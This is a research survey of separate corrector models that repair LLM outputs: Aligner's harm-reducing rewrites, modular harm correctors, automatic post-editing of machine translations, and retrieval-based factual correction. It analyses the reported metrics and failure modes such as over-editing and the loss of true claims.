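Aligner (Ji and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to use a separate model to repair harmful answers to dangerous questions. The generators it was tested on are now old, but its training method is simple and the results cover several kinds of failure.

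1. The researchers collected 27,000 questions, many from safety datasets, and had open models answer them.
2. GPT-4, Llama-2-70B and paid annotators revised the answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest. They left an answer alone if it already met the standard. This produced 50,000 sets of a question, an answer and a corrected answer.
3. In a warm-up stage, the corrector saw some of the questions and answers and learned to return each answer unchanged.
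4. It then trained on the full sets, learning to produce the corrected answer from the question and the original.

Call the question *x*, the original answer *y*ₒ and the corrected answer *y*꜀. If μ is the probability that the corrector assigns to a correction, training minimises

−log μ(*y*꜀ | *y*ₒ, *x*)

averaged over the dataset. A system made of a generator and a corrector can reach *y*꜀ through many possible drafts, so its total probability of producing *y*꜀ is at least the probability of writing the draft *y*ₒ times the probability of correcting that draft to *y*꜀. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

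−log π′(*y*꜀ | *x*) ≤ −log μ(*y*꜀ | *y*ₒ, *x*) − log π(*y*ₒ | *x*)

Here π is the generator and π′ is the combined system. The last term doesn't depend on the corrector, so training the corrector lowers an upper limit on the combined system's error.

The warm-up trains the corrector to copy answers before it learns when to change them, which should help it leave sound answers alone. The warm-up improved results on both safety tests Ji and colleagues used to check it, but they could not determine how much is best. They also found a direction in the corrector's internal activations that controls how much it edits. Pushing the activations one way made the corrector copy the answer, and pushing them the other way made it revise more heavily.

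### Aligner's results by type of failure

The table gives the gains from the 7-billion-parameter corrector for all eleven generators, followed by the averages for the smaller and larger correctors. The empathy test uses emotional messages, and the test labelled reasoning uses a dataset of dialogues and summaries. BeaverTails and HarmfulQA contain harmful prompts, and Ji and colleagues scored the answers to them for helpfulness and harmlessness. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

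| Generator | Empathy | Reasoning | Harmless, BeaverTails | Harmless, HarmfulQA | Helpful, BeaverTails | Helpful, HarmfulQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27.7% | 6.2% | 25.8% | 28.0% | 18.6% | 16.3% | −1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.6% | 6.8% | 9.3% | 7.0% | 9.3% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude 2 | 90.4% | 10.4% | 30.3% | 42.1% | 58.4% | 69.4% | 2.0% |
| Beaver-7B | 98.3% | 83.5% | 12.0% | 6.0% | 21.9% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
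| Alpaca-7B | 99.4% | 78.7% | 47.0% | 70.7% | 34.9% | 38.2% | 11.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 95.4% | 73.6% | 15.9% | 29.3% | 26.4% | 12.0% | 2.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | 94.0% | 49.5% | 16.6% | 18.9% | 37.6% | 21.9% | 2.7% |
| Vicuna-33B | 89.3% | 58.5% | 55.9% | 33.6% | 51.0% | −1.0% | 3.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 95.6% | 98.8% | 7.4% | 22.1% | 19.9% | −5.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 96.6% | 70.8% | 10.3% | 28.6% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 1.7% |
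| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 95.0% | 70.1% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 5.2% | −6.6% | 9.1% |
| **Average, 7B corrector** | 82.5% | 55.2% | 21.2% | 26.4% | 27.6% | 16.1% | 4.0% |
| Average, 2B corrector | 66.6% | 36.4% | 19.7% | 23.4% | 17.0% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| Average, 13B corrector | 85.6% | 59.8% | 24.5% | 27.4% | 22.4% | 17.9% | 6.0% |

The gain in harmlessness depends heavily on how safe the generator's answers already were. Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, gained 70.7% on HarmfulQA, while Llama-2-70B-Chat, which was already cautious, gained 4.1%. On TruthfulQA the gains were small, and GPT-4's answers got slightly worse with all three correctors, as one might expect from a rewriter with no evidence to check claims against.

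### What the percentages measure

A gain of 21.2% in harmlessness does not mean that the corrector repaired 21.2% of the harmful answers. Judges compared each original answer with the corrected one, and Ji and colleagues calculated

gain = (wins − losses) / (wins + losses + ties)

where a win means that the judge preferred the correction. In 100 comparisons, a corrector with 21 wins and 79 ties gets a gain of 21%. So does one with 60 wins, 39 losses and one tie, although it made 39 answers worse. The percentages therefore can't supply recovery and harm rates.

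The scores also can't be compared directly across tests. Almost any reply to an upset person can be more sympathetic, so a corrector could win nearly every comparison on empathy. It has fewer chances to win on harmlessness if many of the original answers were already harmless. The formula counts every win equally, whether the corrector removed instructions for a crime or a slightly rude phrase. So 82.5% on empathy and 21.2% on harmlessness don't show that the corrector is four times better at improving empathy than harmlessness. The TruthfulQA score may be on a different scale, because Ji and colleagues give the formula only for helpfulness and harmlessness.

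The choice of tests also explains why the paper reports two different average helpfulness gains for the 7B corrector. The 68.9% in the abstract is the average for empathy and reasoning (82.5% and 55.2%). The 21.9% in the results section is the average of the helpfulness scores on the two sets of harmful prompts (27.6% and 16.1%), so it is the relevant figure for whether answers to dangerous questions become more helpful.

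The judging has weaknesses too. GPT-4 did much of it and had written about 43% of the corrections in the training data, so it may have preferred answers in its own style. The corrector made Claude 2's answers more than three times as long on average, which could have swayed the judge, although it shortened the Llama-2 models' answers. A blind human evaluation of the 2B corrector gave similar results. For GPT-4's answers, the harmlessness gain was 25.4% with human judges and 29.2% with GPT-4 as the judge.

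Across four generators, Aligner, a separate corrector, had a higher gain than two methods of self-revision in six of eight comparisons. When GPT-4 criticised and revised its own answers, its helpfulness gain was 26.6%, compared with 17.5% from Aligner. Its harmlessness gain was 15.3%, compared with 26.9% from Aligner. Judges also preferred Aligner's corrections to the best of ten fresh attempts, by an average of 14.5% and 19.0% on the two harmlessness tests. Ji and colleagues do not explain how they chose the best attempt, so it is hard to tell how strong this baseline was.

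### A separate corrector for each harm

Aligner uses one corrector for everything. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) uses six, for profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence and other harm. A router reads the prompt and the answer and chooses a corrector, or returns the original answer if it finds no harm. Developers can add a corrector for a new kind of harm by retraining only the router.

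The router and correctors are adapters, small sets of extra weights that run on top of the generator without changing its original weights. They can reuse the computation the generator has already done on the conversation, which saves time when the conversation is long. Adding them requires access to the generator's weights, so customers of a closed model couldn't do it themselves, though they could use Aligner.

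The next table shows how often two judge models, Llama 70B and Mixtral 24B, preferred the corrected answer to the original on BeaverTails. All versions in the table are based on Granite 3.3 2B, an open model from IBM. The untrained version is the ordinary model prompted to correct the answer.

| Harm | Untrained model | Trained corrector alone | Router and correctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 95% |
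| Unethical behaviour | 99% / 99% | 98% / 99% | 97% / 90% |
| Social bias | 98% / 98% | 100% / 99% | 96% / 92% |
| Other harm | 96% / 96% | 97% / 96% | 86% / 87% |
| Profanity | 91% / 88% | 95% / 93% | 79% / 83% |
| Sexual content | 88% / 60% | 88% / 56% | 56% / 67% |

These are plain win rates, so they aren't comparable with Aligner's gains. Training made little difference, and the full system did worse than the untrained model on most types of harm. Router errors may partly explain this, since the trained correctors did better without the router. On the other two benchmarks, SafeRLHF and HarmfulQA, the full system's win rates were mostly above 90%, but the untrained model again did about as well.

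Only models judged these corrections. Park's results are a reason for caution about model judges, and the two used here disagree widely about sexual content. The test answers came from the unsafe side of each dataset, so the win rates don't show how often the system spoils a harmless answer. The router also picks only one corrector, although an answer can be both violent and biased.

### Refusals and new answers

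The judges in that study compared answers on the harm in question. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can miss whether a correction is still relevant to the prompt. A refusal could win easily because it contains no violence or bias.

The training data also make the rewriter more likely to replace an answer than to edit it. Campbell and colleagues had no edited answers to learn from, so they paired each unsafe answer with a safe answer to the same prompt. In one example, a user asks for help with a question about psychology, and the unsafe answer immediately offers advice on manipulating somebody. The safe answer comes from a different conversation and asks what the user would like to know. It is a good reply, but it keeps nothing from the unsafe answer.

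Ji and colleagues told GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B to neutralise the harmful parts of each answer, change as little as possible and avoid writing a new answer. But the edited answer in their instructions' example is a new one. A user wants to embarrass someone who embarrassed them, and the original answer suggests messing with the person's things and telling others about their flaws. The edited answer drops these ideas and recommends working on one's self-confidence.

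Aligner also learned to replace harmful answers. When asked how to traumatise someone physically without being arrested, Alpaca-7B listed slapping, biting and kicking. Aligner's corrected answer says that this would be harmful and recommends respectful communication. It could not keep any of the original list because every item was harmful. A filter with a stock refusal would have given the user much the same protection with less computation.

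A rewriter can help more when the prompt contains a legitimate need. When a parent told Alpaca-7B that their daughter had watched YouTube against the rules, the model recommended taking away her tablet. Aligner's rewrite acknowledged the parent's anger and suggested talking to the daughter and letting her earn the tablet back. This may be better advice, but Aligner produced it by answering the question again, not by repairing the first answer.

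Replacement can also make a cautious model less useful. With the 7B corrector, Llama-2-70B-Chat became slightly more harmless on HarmfulQA but lost 6.6% in helpfulness. When a user asked GPT-4 for brothels in Tokyo that accept foreigners, it declined in one sentence. The 13B corrector expanded this into a paragraph that still declined, but also suggested joining a community group and warned about sex with minors, which the user had not mentioned.

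## Translation errors and post-editing

A machine translation usually contains text worth keeping, which a harmful answer may not, and the source text shows what the translation should mean. Translators correct such drafts by hand, a job called post-editing. In automatic post-editing, a model or program corrects the draft, normally with both the source and the draft as input.

*LangMark* (2025) documents human post-editing in a dataset of 206,983 English segments, with machine translations into seven languages and corrections by professional linguists. The linguists compared each draft with the source, kept as much of the draft as they could, changed the rest and checked the terminology against the client's glossaries.

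### What the source adds

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs yearly competitions in translation and related tasks. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), a report on one of these competitions, gives an example in which the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") has the draft translation "I don't speak Spanish!"

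The draft is good English. A corrector without the Italian source might remove the exclamation mark, but it would have no reason to change "I" or "Spanish". Those two words are meaning errors, which a reader can find only by comparing the draft with the source, whereas fluency errors, such as bad grammar or a misspelling, are visible in the translation alone.

A corrector can detect some meaning errors from the translation alone but needs the source text to fix them. In one LangMark example, the German draft of a marketing text translated "pitch" with the word for tar, which a corrector might notice is out of place in a sales document. Another draft had a stray percent sign where the source had the placeholder for a filter's name.

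Dropped content is harder to notice because there is no wrong word to find. In one LangMark source, users are told that they "might see a new tab opening instead of a new window". The Portuguese draft left out "opening" and still read naturally. GPT-4o, which had the source, put the word back. This omission barely changed the meaning, but a translation that drops a "not" can read just as naturally.

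### Editing a strong draft

The LangMark drafts came from a translation system built for one software company's documents. It scored well above Google Translate, DeepL and two other commercial services on the same texts. Eight language models then edited the drafts, each with 20 similar segments and their human corrections as examples.

The table shows results for two of the models on chrF, which compares short sequences of letters with the human-edited version. Higher is better.

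| Language | Draft | Change by GPT-4o | Change by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 68.90 | +0.78 | −0.27 |
| Japanese | 70.22 | +3.72 | −3.08 |
| German | 81.29 | +0.12 | −2.85 |
| French | 81.96 | +0.79 | −1.65 |
| Spanish | 86.07 | +0.55 | −3.34 |
| Portuguese | 89.44 | −0.23 | −2.97 |
| Italian | 89.58 | +0.21 | −4.48 |

GPT-4o improved the translations in six of the seven languages, though mostly by less than a point, and Claude made them worse in all seven. Claude edited more of the segments that needed editing than GPT-4o did, but it also edited more that didn't. Without the examples, GPT-4o improved the translations in only four languages.

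The models date from 2024, and the test favours editors that change little. The linguists corrected the same drafts, so the human version keeps much of their wording, and an equally good rewording scores lower.

Strong drafts still contain errors worth fixing. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) reports a human check of one strong system's translations in nine languages, which found at least one major error in 15.8% of segments from WMT's 2024 test set and in 24.0% from the harder 2026 set. At least three quarters of the segments had no major error, so by the break-even formula even a low harm rate can cancel the gains from fixing the rest.

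### Confident but wrong edits

A weaker draft should therefore gain more from editing. *Confident but Wrong* (Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested this on translations from English into Sinhala, Marathi and Tamil, using small models trained on human post-edits. It measured the translation edit rate (TER), which is roughly the number of changes per 100 words needed to turn a translation into the human-edited version, so lower is better. The results below are for the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3.

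| Drafts | Unedited | Edited | Edited with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala literature | 24.98 | 25.85 | 24.98 |
| Sinhala, from a weaker translator | 59.19 | 56.89 | 55.21 |
| Marathi | 22.93 | 22.24 | 21.73 |
| Tamil news | 20.57 | 21.77 | 20.68 |

As expected, editing improved the weak Sinhala drafts and made the strong literary ones worse. But it also improved the Marathi drafts, which were about as good as the literary Sinhala ones, and the Sinhala news drafts, which were the strongest of all, with a TER of 7.93.

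Wijesiri and colleagues think the difference comes from the human edits. In the news texts, editors mostly fixed punctuation and spelling, which a model can learn from examples. In the literary texts, about half of the edits were purely stylistic, and different editors fixed the same kind of problem in conflicting ways. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational. Removing the stylistic edits from the training data did not help, which the researchers attribute to inconsistency in the remaining edits.

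The last column of the table shows a simple remedy for over-editing. As the editor writes each word, its probability *p* is adjusted by a penalty:

adjusted probability ∝ *p* × exp(−λ*d*)

Here *d* is 0 if the word occurs near the same place in the draft and 1 if it doesn't. At λ = 2, which was best for Marathi and the weak Sinhala drafts, a new word's probability falls by a factor of about 7.4 relative to the draft's own words. At high values of λ the editor copies the draft, which was this model's best result for literary Sinhala.

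Relaxing the penalty where the editor was confident gave worse results than a fixed penalty. The editor's confidence was almost useless for deciding which edits to keep. In the literary texts, the editor assigned an average probability of 0.81 to its correct edits and 0.80 to its unnecessary ones. When it wrongly copied a word that the human had changed, its average was 0.95, the same as when it was right to copy.

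### How often correct text changes

The same study counted the literary edits by token (a word or part of a word). Unnecessary edits made up 5.2% of all tokens and correct edits 1.2%, while the editor missed another 29.0% that the human had changed. These counts are rough, because some of the edits counted as unnecessary must have been harmless or even useful. In the weak Sinhala drafts, unnecessary edits outnumbered correct ones by five to one under the same method, yet editing brought those drafts closer to the human version.

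A larger model did not solve the problem. Wijesiri and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 200 literary sentences with their draft translations and asked it first to decide whether each draft contained a genuine error.

| | GPT-5.2 chose to edit | GPT-5.2 chose to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Human had edited the draft | 144 | 2 |
| Human had left it alone | 48 | 6 |

GPT-5.2 flagged 89% of the drafts that the human had left unchanged. It flagged drafts that needed editing at only 1.1 times the rate of drafts that did not, so using it to choose which drafts to edit was barely better than editing all of them. After it edited the sentences it had flagged, the translation edit rate (TER, where lower is better) rose from 28.82 to 36.75.

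Instructing GPT-5.2 to make as few changes as possible and leave style alone wasn't enough either. When it edited all 200 sentences with this prompt, the TER was 37.51. Adding five examples, two of which showed a draft left unchanged, lowered the TER to 34.93, still well above that of the unedited drafts.

However, TER also penalises good rewording, and no Sinhala speaker judged the edited sentences for quality. Some of the 48 flagged drafts may have contained errors that the human editor missed. The 89% is therefore a false-alarm rate measured against one set of human decisions, and the share of correct sentences that GPT-5.2 made worse could be much lower.

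### Giving the editor the whole document

Human judges can rate machine edits more favorably. In *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?*, Kim and Kim (2026) had GPT-4o mini edit English-to-Korean translations. The model saw only the segment and its source in one setup, and also saw the complete source document and draft translation in the other. Three professional translators then ranked five versions of each of 886 segments from best (1) to worst (5).

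| Version | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Machine-edited with the document | 2.22 |
| Machine-edited without the document | 2.39 |
| Human-edited | 2.58 |
| Human reference translation | 3.32 |
| Unedited machine draft | 4.49 |

The paper labels the last version "Human Translation", but it appears to be the machine draft, based on the paper's list of the five versions. If so, editing improved the drafts by about two places, and the translators liked the machine's edits at least as much as the human ones.

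The document itself added little. The two machine-edited versions differed by 0.17, just short of the 0.19 needed for statistical significance, while the average number of tokens per segment rose from 284 to about 15,700.

Extra context can also do damage. When the editor corrected a translation of the heading "A final push for female equality" without the document, the result was still a heading, but with the document it added two sentences about the World Bank's plans from elsewhere in the article. Outputs like this still scored about 0.78, which is relatively high, on COMET, an automatic metric trained on human quality ratings. The open model Llama 3 8B was especially prone to rewriting everything when it had the document, although it does not officially support Korean and can read much less text at once.

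A source helps by determining what the translation should say, but a document also contains many true sentences that don't belong in the segment. The prompt had told the models not to copy from the document.

### Marking errors before editing

Showing an editor where the errors are can help keep it from changing too much. Kocmi and colleagues distinguish two forms of post-editing. In blind post-editing, the editor receives only the source and the draft. In span-assisted post-editing, it also receives marks around the faulty words, with a label for how serious each error is.

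In blind post-editing, the editor sees the source "Non parliamo italiano" and the translation "I don't speak Spanish!" and has to find the errors itself. It might return "We don't speak Italian", or it might return "None of us can speak the Italian language", which has roughly the right meaning but changes more than it needs to.

In span-assisted post-editing, a person or program has already marked the errors, in this case "I", "Spanish" and the exclamation mark. The editor replaces those and keeps "don't speak". If only "Spanish" is marked, an editor that follows the marks exactly will return "I don't speak Italian!", which still has the wrong speaker. Marks can prevent unnecessary edits, but such an editor will miss any unmarked error.

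Omissions need a different kind of mark because the draft has no span of text to mark where words are missing. In *Diagnose, Then Repair*, Wang and Wu (2026) have the marking model write out the text to insert. Claude Opus 4.5 lists each error with its type, severity and a suggested replacement, and a second model makes only those changes. They tested the system on 5,000 segments of online-shopping text in each of six languages, using draft translations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

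The table gives COMET scores, where higher is better. In the middle column, Opus diagnosed the errors and edited the text in one step. In the last column, Opus diagnosed the errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 edited the text.

| Language | Draft | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 86.39 | 89.38 | 89.93 |
| Chinese | 87.76 | 88.70 | 90.80 |
| Spanish | 83.01 | 89.59 | 90.93 |
| French | 87.19 | 90.83 | 90.81 |
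| Italian | 87.36 | 91.25 | 91.05 |
| Japanese | 89.08 | 93.48 | 92.87 |

Separating the steps helped in three languages and made no difference or hurt slightly in the others. Most of the improvement came from similar segments of the company's past translations, which the marking model also received. Without them, the two-step gain in German was 0.18 points instead of 3.54. These segments probably gave the system the company's preferred wording, which the reference translations share. A second automatic score, which does not use a reference, fell in Italian and Japanese after both kinds of editing.

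Wang and Wu argue that separate diagnosis reduces unnecessary rewriting, but they do not report how much correct text either method changed. Both methods diagnose errors, so the comparison shows the effect of splitting the work between two models, not the effect of error marks. In a second round of editing on the German texts, five of seven models lowered the score, one left it unchanged and one raised it by 0.14, which suggests that over-editing remained a risk.

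*Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation* (2019) compares editing with and without marks more directly. It reports that marking individual words as good or bad gave a small but significant improvement over automatic post-editing alone, while deciding whether to edit a sentence based on its overall quality score made results marginally worse. This fits the idea that an editor needs to know where an error is, but the systems are much older than today's language models.

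Kocmi and colleagues also had their translation model mark and edit its own drafts. On WMT's 2026 test set, this raised the average quality score, assigned by a GPT-5.6 judge, from 83.6 to 84.4. But the model's success rate at following a glossary fell from 89.7% to 87.9%, and its scores for long documents and for preserving file formats also fell slightly. An editor that looks only for translation errors may undo choices that the customer asked for.

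The same team also used marking and editing to produce training data. One model marked the errors in a draft, another fixed them, and they repeated this until no major error remained, up to ten times. The translation model then learned to prefer the corrected version to its own draft. The training stage built mainly on these pairs raised the model's quality score on an earlier test from 76.2 to 80.1. The two gains are not directly comparable, but they suggest that corrections may improve translation more when used as training data than when used to repair individual texts.

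WMT last held a competition in automatic translation correction in 2025. Entrants received the source, the draft and information about its quality, including marked errors, and the organisers favoured systems that improved the translation with few changes. Lavie and colleagues conclude that minimal editing is difficult even with this help. The systems could improve the drafts but often moved them further from the human reference translations. In a separate task, models also had trouble marking errors accurately, so automatic marks are an unreliable guide for a corrector.

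The evaluation tasks for WMT (2026) do not include correction. In one, systems must identify translations that contain no errors and can be published unchanged. GPT-5.2 disagreed with the human editor on this decision for 48 of the 54 Sinhala sentences that the editor left untouched.

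## Factual errors

A translation editor can check a draft against its source text, but an answer that a model wrote from memory has no source, so a factual corrector has to find one. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) built *RARR*, a rewriter that searches the web for evidence about an answer and edits what the evidence contradicts. Later factual correctors, including *FactCorrector*, follow much the same procedure.

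### Checking one claim at a time

One of the examples in RARR's instructions is an answer stating that a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. RARR handles it in four steps:

1. A language model writes questions about each point that needs checking, such as how often nostrils switch.
2. The system searches Google for each question and keeps the most relevant passage.
3. The model works out what the answer and the passage each imply about the question and decides whether they agree. Here the passage gives two hours.
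4. If they disagree, the model picks out the faulty words and replaces them. The system rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or half the text.

Without the third step, the editor changes something in response to every passage. When Gao and colleagues removed that step, the editor replaced "ocean currents" with "ballast water" in a statement about how a starfish had reached the Great Barrier Reef, because a general page about invasive species described ballast water as a major pathway.

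*FactCorrector* judges the evidence jointly and adds a final check. It splits the answer into short sentences that each make one claim, and retrieves up to three Google results for each. A model then labels the links between passages and claims, and between passages, as support or contradiction, and gives each label a probability. The system combines these probabilities to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. Every claim starts with a probability of 0.5, and a passage from a reliable source starts at 0.99. A claim counts as true if it ends above 0.5, false if it ends below, and unverified if it stays at 0.5.

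A rewriting model receives the false claims with the passages connected to them, and removes the unverified claims. The system then calculates the precision of the new answer:

precision = supported claims / all claims

It keeps the rewrite only if precision has risen, and repeats the process until precision reaches a target or stops improving. Because the procedure starts from claims in the answer, it can't detect missing statements.

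### FactCorrector's data and results

The developers tested the system with four open models on three sets of answers. The first was 200 answers from VELI5, a dataset they built from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of VELI5's answers are popular answers written by people, and half are deliberately false answers written by a model. The second set was 183 short biographies by ChatGPT. The third was 200 answers to history questions, which typically had precision above 89% before correction.

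FactCorrector was compared with two simple prompts and two earlier systems. With the "memory only" prompt, the model corrects the answer from its own knowledge. With the "one search" prompt, it receives search results for the original question and is told to ignore its own knowledge. The earlier systems are CRITIC, which alternates between searching and revising, and RAC, which checks each claim against the search results for that claim alone.

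The table shows the relative gain in precision, averaged over the four models. The gain is 2(after − before)/(after + before), so zero means no change.

| Corrector | VELI5 | Biographies | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0.27 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| One search | 0.28 | 0.39 | −0.03 |
| CRITIC | 0.15 | 0.19 | −0.08 |
| RAC | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| FactCorrector | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.02 |

On VELI5, FactCorrector raised precision by about 21 percentage points, for example from 70% to 93% with Mixtral. But a single search did nearly as well there and equally well on the biographies, so most of the gain on those sets doesn't depend on checking claims separately. The history answers left little room for improvement, and the developers write that every other method lost accuracy on them, but in their own figures, RAC gained accuracy with two of the four models.

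These scores probably overstate how well FactCorrector corrects errors, because the program that scored the results also guided the corrections, using the same language model. The system also keeps a rewrite only when that program's score rises.

A human check of 30 of FactCorrector's VELI5 corrections was less favourable. The original answers averaged 2.3 false claims and 4.4 true ones. FactCorrector fixed 67.4% of the false claims, but it fully preserved only 60.9% of the true ones and lost 27.7% entirely. Per answer, it fixed about 1.6 false claims and lost about 1.2 true ones. The sample is small, but VELI5 uses these corrections as its correct answers, so a model trained on them may also learn to drop true claims.

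### Counting repairs and damage

Here is an example with invented numbers. An answer makes 20 claims, 4 of them false. Suppose the corrector

- detects 75% of the false claims, or 3 of 4;
- raises a false alarm on 12.5% of the true claims, or 2 of 16;
- replaces two of the three detected errors with the right fact and the other with a new error;
- turns half of the true claims it flags into errors and deletes the other half.

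| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 16 | 4 |
| Errors corrected | +2 | −2 |
| True claims turned into errors | −1 | +1 |
| True claims deleted | −1 | 0 |
| After | 16 | 3 |

Two of the original four errors remain, one because the corrector missed it and one because the replacement was also wrong. The corrector added a new error and lost two true claims. Precision rises from 80% (16 of 20 claims) to 84.2% (16 of 19), but the number of true claims is unchanged.

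The corrector fixed 2 of the 4 false claims, a recovery rate of 50%, and turned 1 of the 16 true claims (6.25%) into an error. By the break-even formula, it adds more errors than it removes when more than about 89% of the claims start out true.

### Measured rates for GPT-5.4

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) measured these rates by hand. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini compared each claim with passages from European guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims flagged as contradicted. The researchers ran this three times with each of four search methods, then audited all 606 first-round flags.

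Only 284 of the flags (47%) marked real errors. Another 235 were mistakes by the verifier, 50 concerned claims that another source supported, and 37 concerned claims that followed a different edition of the guideline.

The verifier produced these results despite a low false-alarm rate. A doctor reviewed 100 of the claims it had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and the researchers estimated from this that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 of 14,274. On that estimate, the verifier caught around 39% of the errors and flagged only about 2% of the sound claims, but there were so many sound claims that the false alarms outnumbered the errors it caught. The 39% is very uncertain because the number of missed errors could plausibly be anywhere from 95 to 963.

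Many of the erroneous claims were close to correct. In two answers, the verifier accepted a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute, although the guideline threshold is 170.

The researchers grouped repeated flags of the same claim and followed what happened to each claim. The table leaves out claims that other sources or editions supported.

| Result after correction | Real errors (59) | True claims wrongly flagged (75) |
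|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged at the end | 6 | 8 |
| Different results in different runs | 2 | 5 |

Masimov and colleagues attribute most of the harm from correction to the verifier. It flags correct claims as wrong, and the rewriter often changes them. A second model, GPT-5.4, reviewed the cases where correction had done harm and would not have flagged 45.5% of them, so a better verifier might have prevented some of the harm.

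They also report that only 1.7% of the final answers contained a genuine error, and that corrections had introduced 17 of the 49 errors in those answers. But this count covers only claims that the verifier still rejected at the end, not errors it accepted, so the true figure is probably much higher.

Running the system three times and combining the flags found 71–80% of the known errors, compared with 36–41% for a single run. False alarms accumulate too, so the method would help most if a person reviewed the flags before anything changed.

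### What the evidence supplies

An error is easiest to repair when the evidence contradicts the claim and supplies the correct fact. In RARR's tests, one answer said that an Indian pay commission reported in 2016. The search found a page that gave the date as 19 November 2015, and the editor changed the year to 2015.

Tan, Huang and Wu (2025), in *FRED*, trained small models to mark each factual error in an answer and, where possible, replace it. For training, they took answers about company finances that agreed with a supplied document and inserted six types of error: wrong numbers, dates, entities and relations, contradictions, and unverifiable statements. The document therefore contained the right value for any number or date they had changed.

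The table gives the F1 score for deciding whether a passage contained an error, then the range of factual scores that three judge models gave the edited passages. Both kinds of score run from 0 to 100.

| Editor | Detection | Factual score |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | – | 40.1–43.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 77.8 | 40.1–41.8 |
| OpenAI o3 | 90.3 | 90.4–94.5 |
| Phi-4-mini, fine-tuned | 88.3 | 69.2–78.4 |
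| Phi-4, fine-tuned | 97.5 | 84.6–91.4 |

GPT-4.1 mini detected many of the faulty passages but repaired almost none of them. The fine-tuned Phi-4 was the best detector, but two of the three judges preferred o3's edits. Phi-4 was trained on the same kinds of inserted errors used in the test, so it may do less well on errors that models make naturally.

Evidence can refute a claim without supplying a replacement. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) gives the example of Google's Bard, which credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Such pictures had already existed for nearly two decades. That refutes the claim but doesn't establish what the telescope was the first to do. An editor can make the statement true by deleting "very first", but if it had to replace every error, it would have to guess.

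When a search finds nothing relevant to a claim, RARR keeps the claim, FactCorrector removes it, and FRED's models leave it in place with a label. Keeping such claims leaves fabrications in the text, but deleting them loses true statements that nobody bothers to write down. For example, searches about whether video games require electricity tend to return articles on related subjects.

The evidence can also be false or concern something other than the claim. RARR changed the network of a 1980s television series from NBC to MeTV because it had found a page advertising reruns. *FactCorrector* tested its system on 100 true claims, each paired with one passage that supported it and one that falsely contradicted it. According to a judge model, the system preserved the meaning of 87% of the claims with Mixtral, but only 66% with GPT-OSS and 60% with Llama.

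Even a correct repair can leave the rest of the answer inconsistent. RARR changed an answer to say that Homer Simpson has four fingers instead of five, but kept the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), researchers replaced a wrong fact with the correct one and had the model rewrite the rest of the answer. The share of answers with later errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Inserting a different wrong fact helped about as much, so the improvement may not have depended on the new fact being true.

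### Correctors with and without retrieval

In the same study, models asked directly for the missing fact gave it correctly on only 2 of 111 items. A corrector that relied on the same model's memory would seldom have supplied the correct fact. Aligner's small gains on TruthfulQA fit this pattern.

*SERC* (2026) compares Chain-of-Verification with and without retrieval. In this correction method, a model writes questions about its own answer, answers them separately and then revises the original answer. The table shows results for biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter model. The last column is the product of the first two, so it is approximate.

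| Version | Precision | Claims per answer | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 59.8% | 23.9 | 14.3 |
| Chain-of-Verification, no retrieval | 55.5% | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Chain-of-Verification, with retrieval | 72.7% | 17.7 | 12.9 |
| RARR | 80.0% | 23.0 | 18.4 |
| SERC | 85.7% | 18.5 | 15.9 |

Without retrieval, the revised answers were shorter and less accurate. Larger models can do better from memory, at least on familiar subjects. In FactCorrector's tests, revising from memory worked nearly as well as using search on VELI5, possibly because the models had seen similar Reddit threads in training. But with GPT-OSS, revising from memory lowered precision on the biographies and the history answers.

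For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, retrieving evidence mainly reduced the share of right answers that correction spoiled. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports results on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. Chain-of-Verification fixed 52.1% of the wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of the right ones. RARR, which retrieves evidence, fixed 51.3% and spoiled 4.5%. This raises the initial accuracy above which correction spoils more answers than it fixes from about 89% to 92%.

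A trained detector still needs evidence. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model to detect, locate and correct eleven kinds of error without searching. It distinguished faulty from sound outputs with 89.1% accuracy overall, but its F1 on misremembered facts was only 35.9 because it often classified them as sound. The researchers attribute this mostly to a lack of background knowledge.

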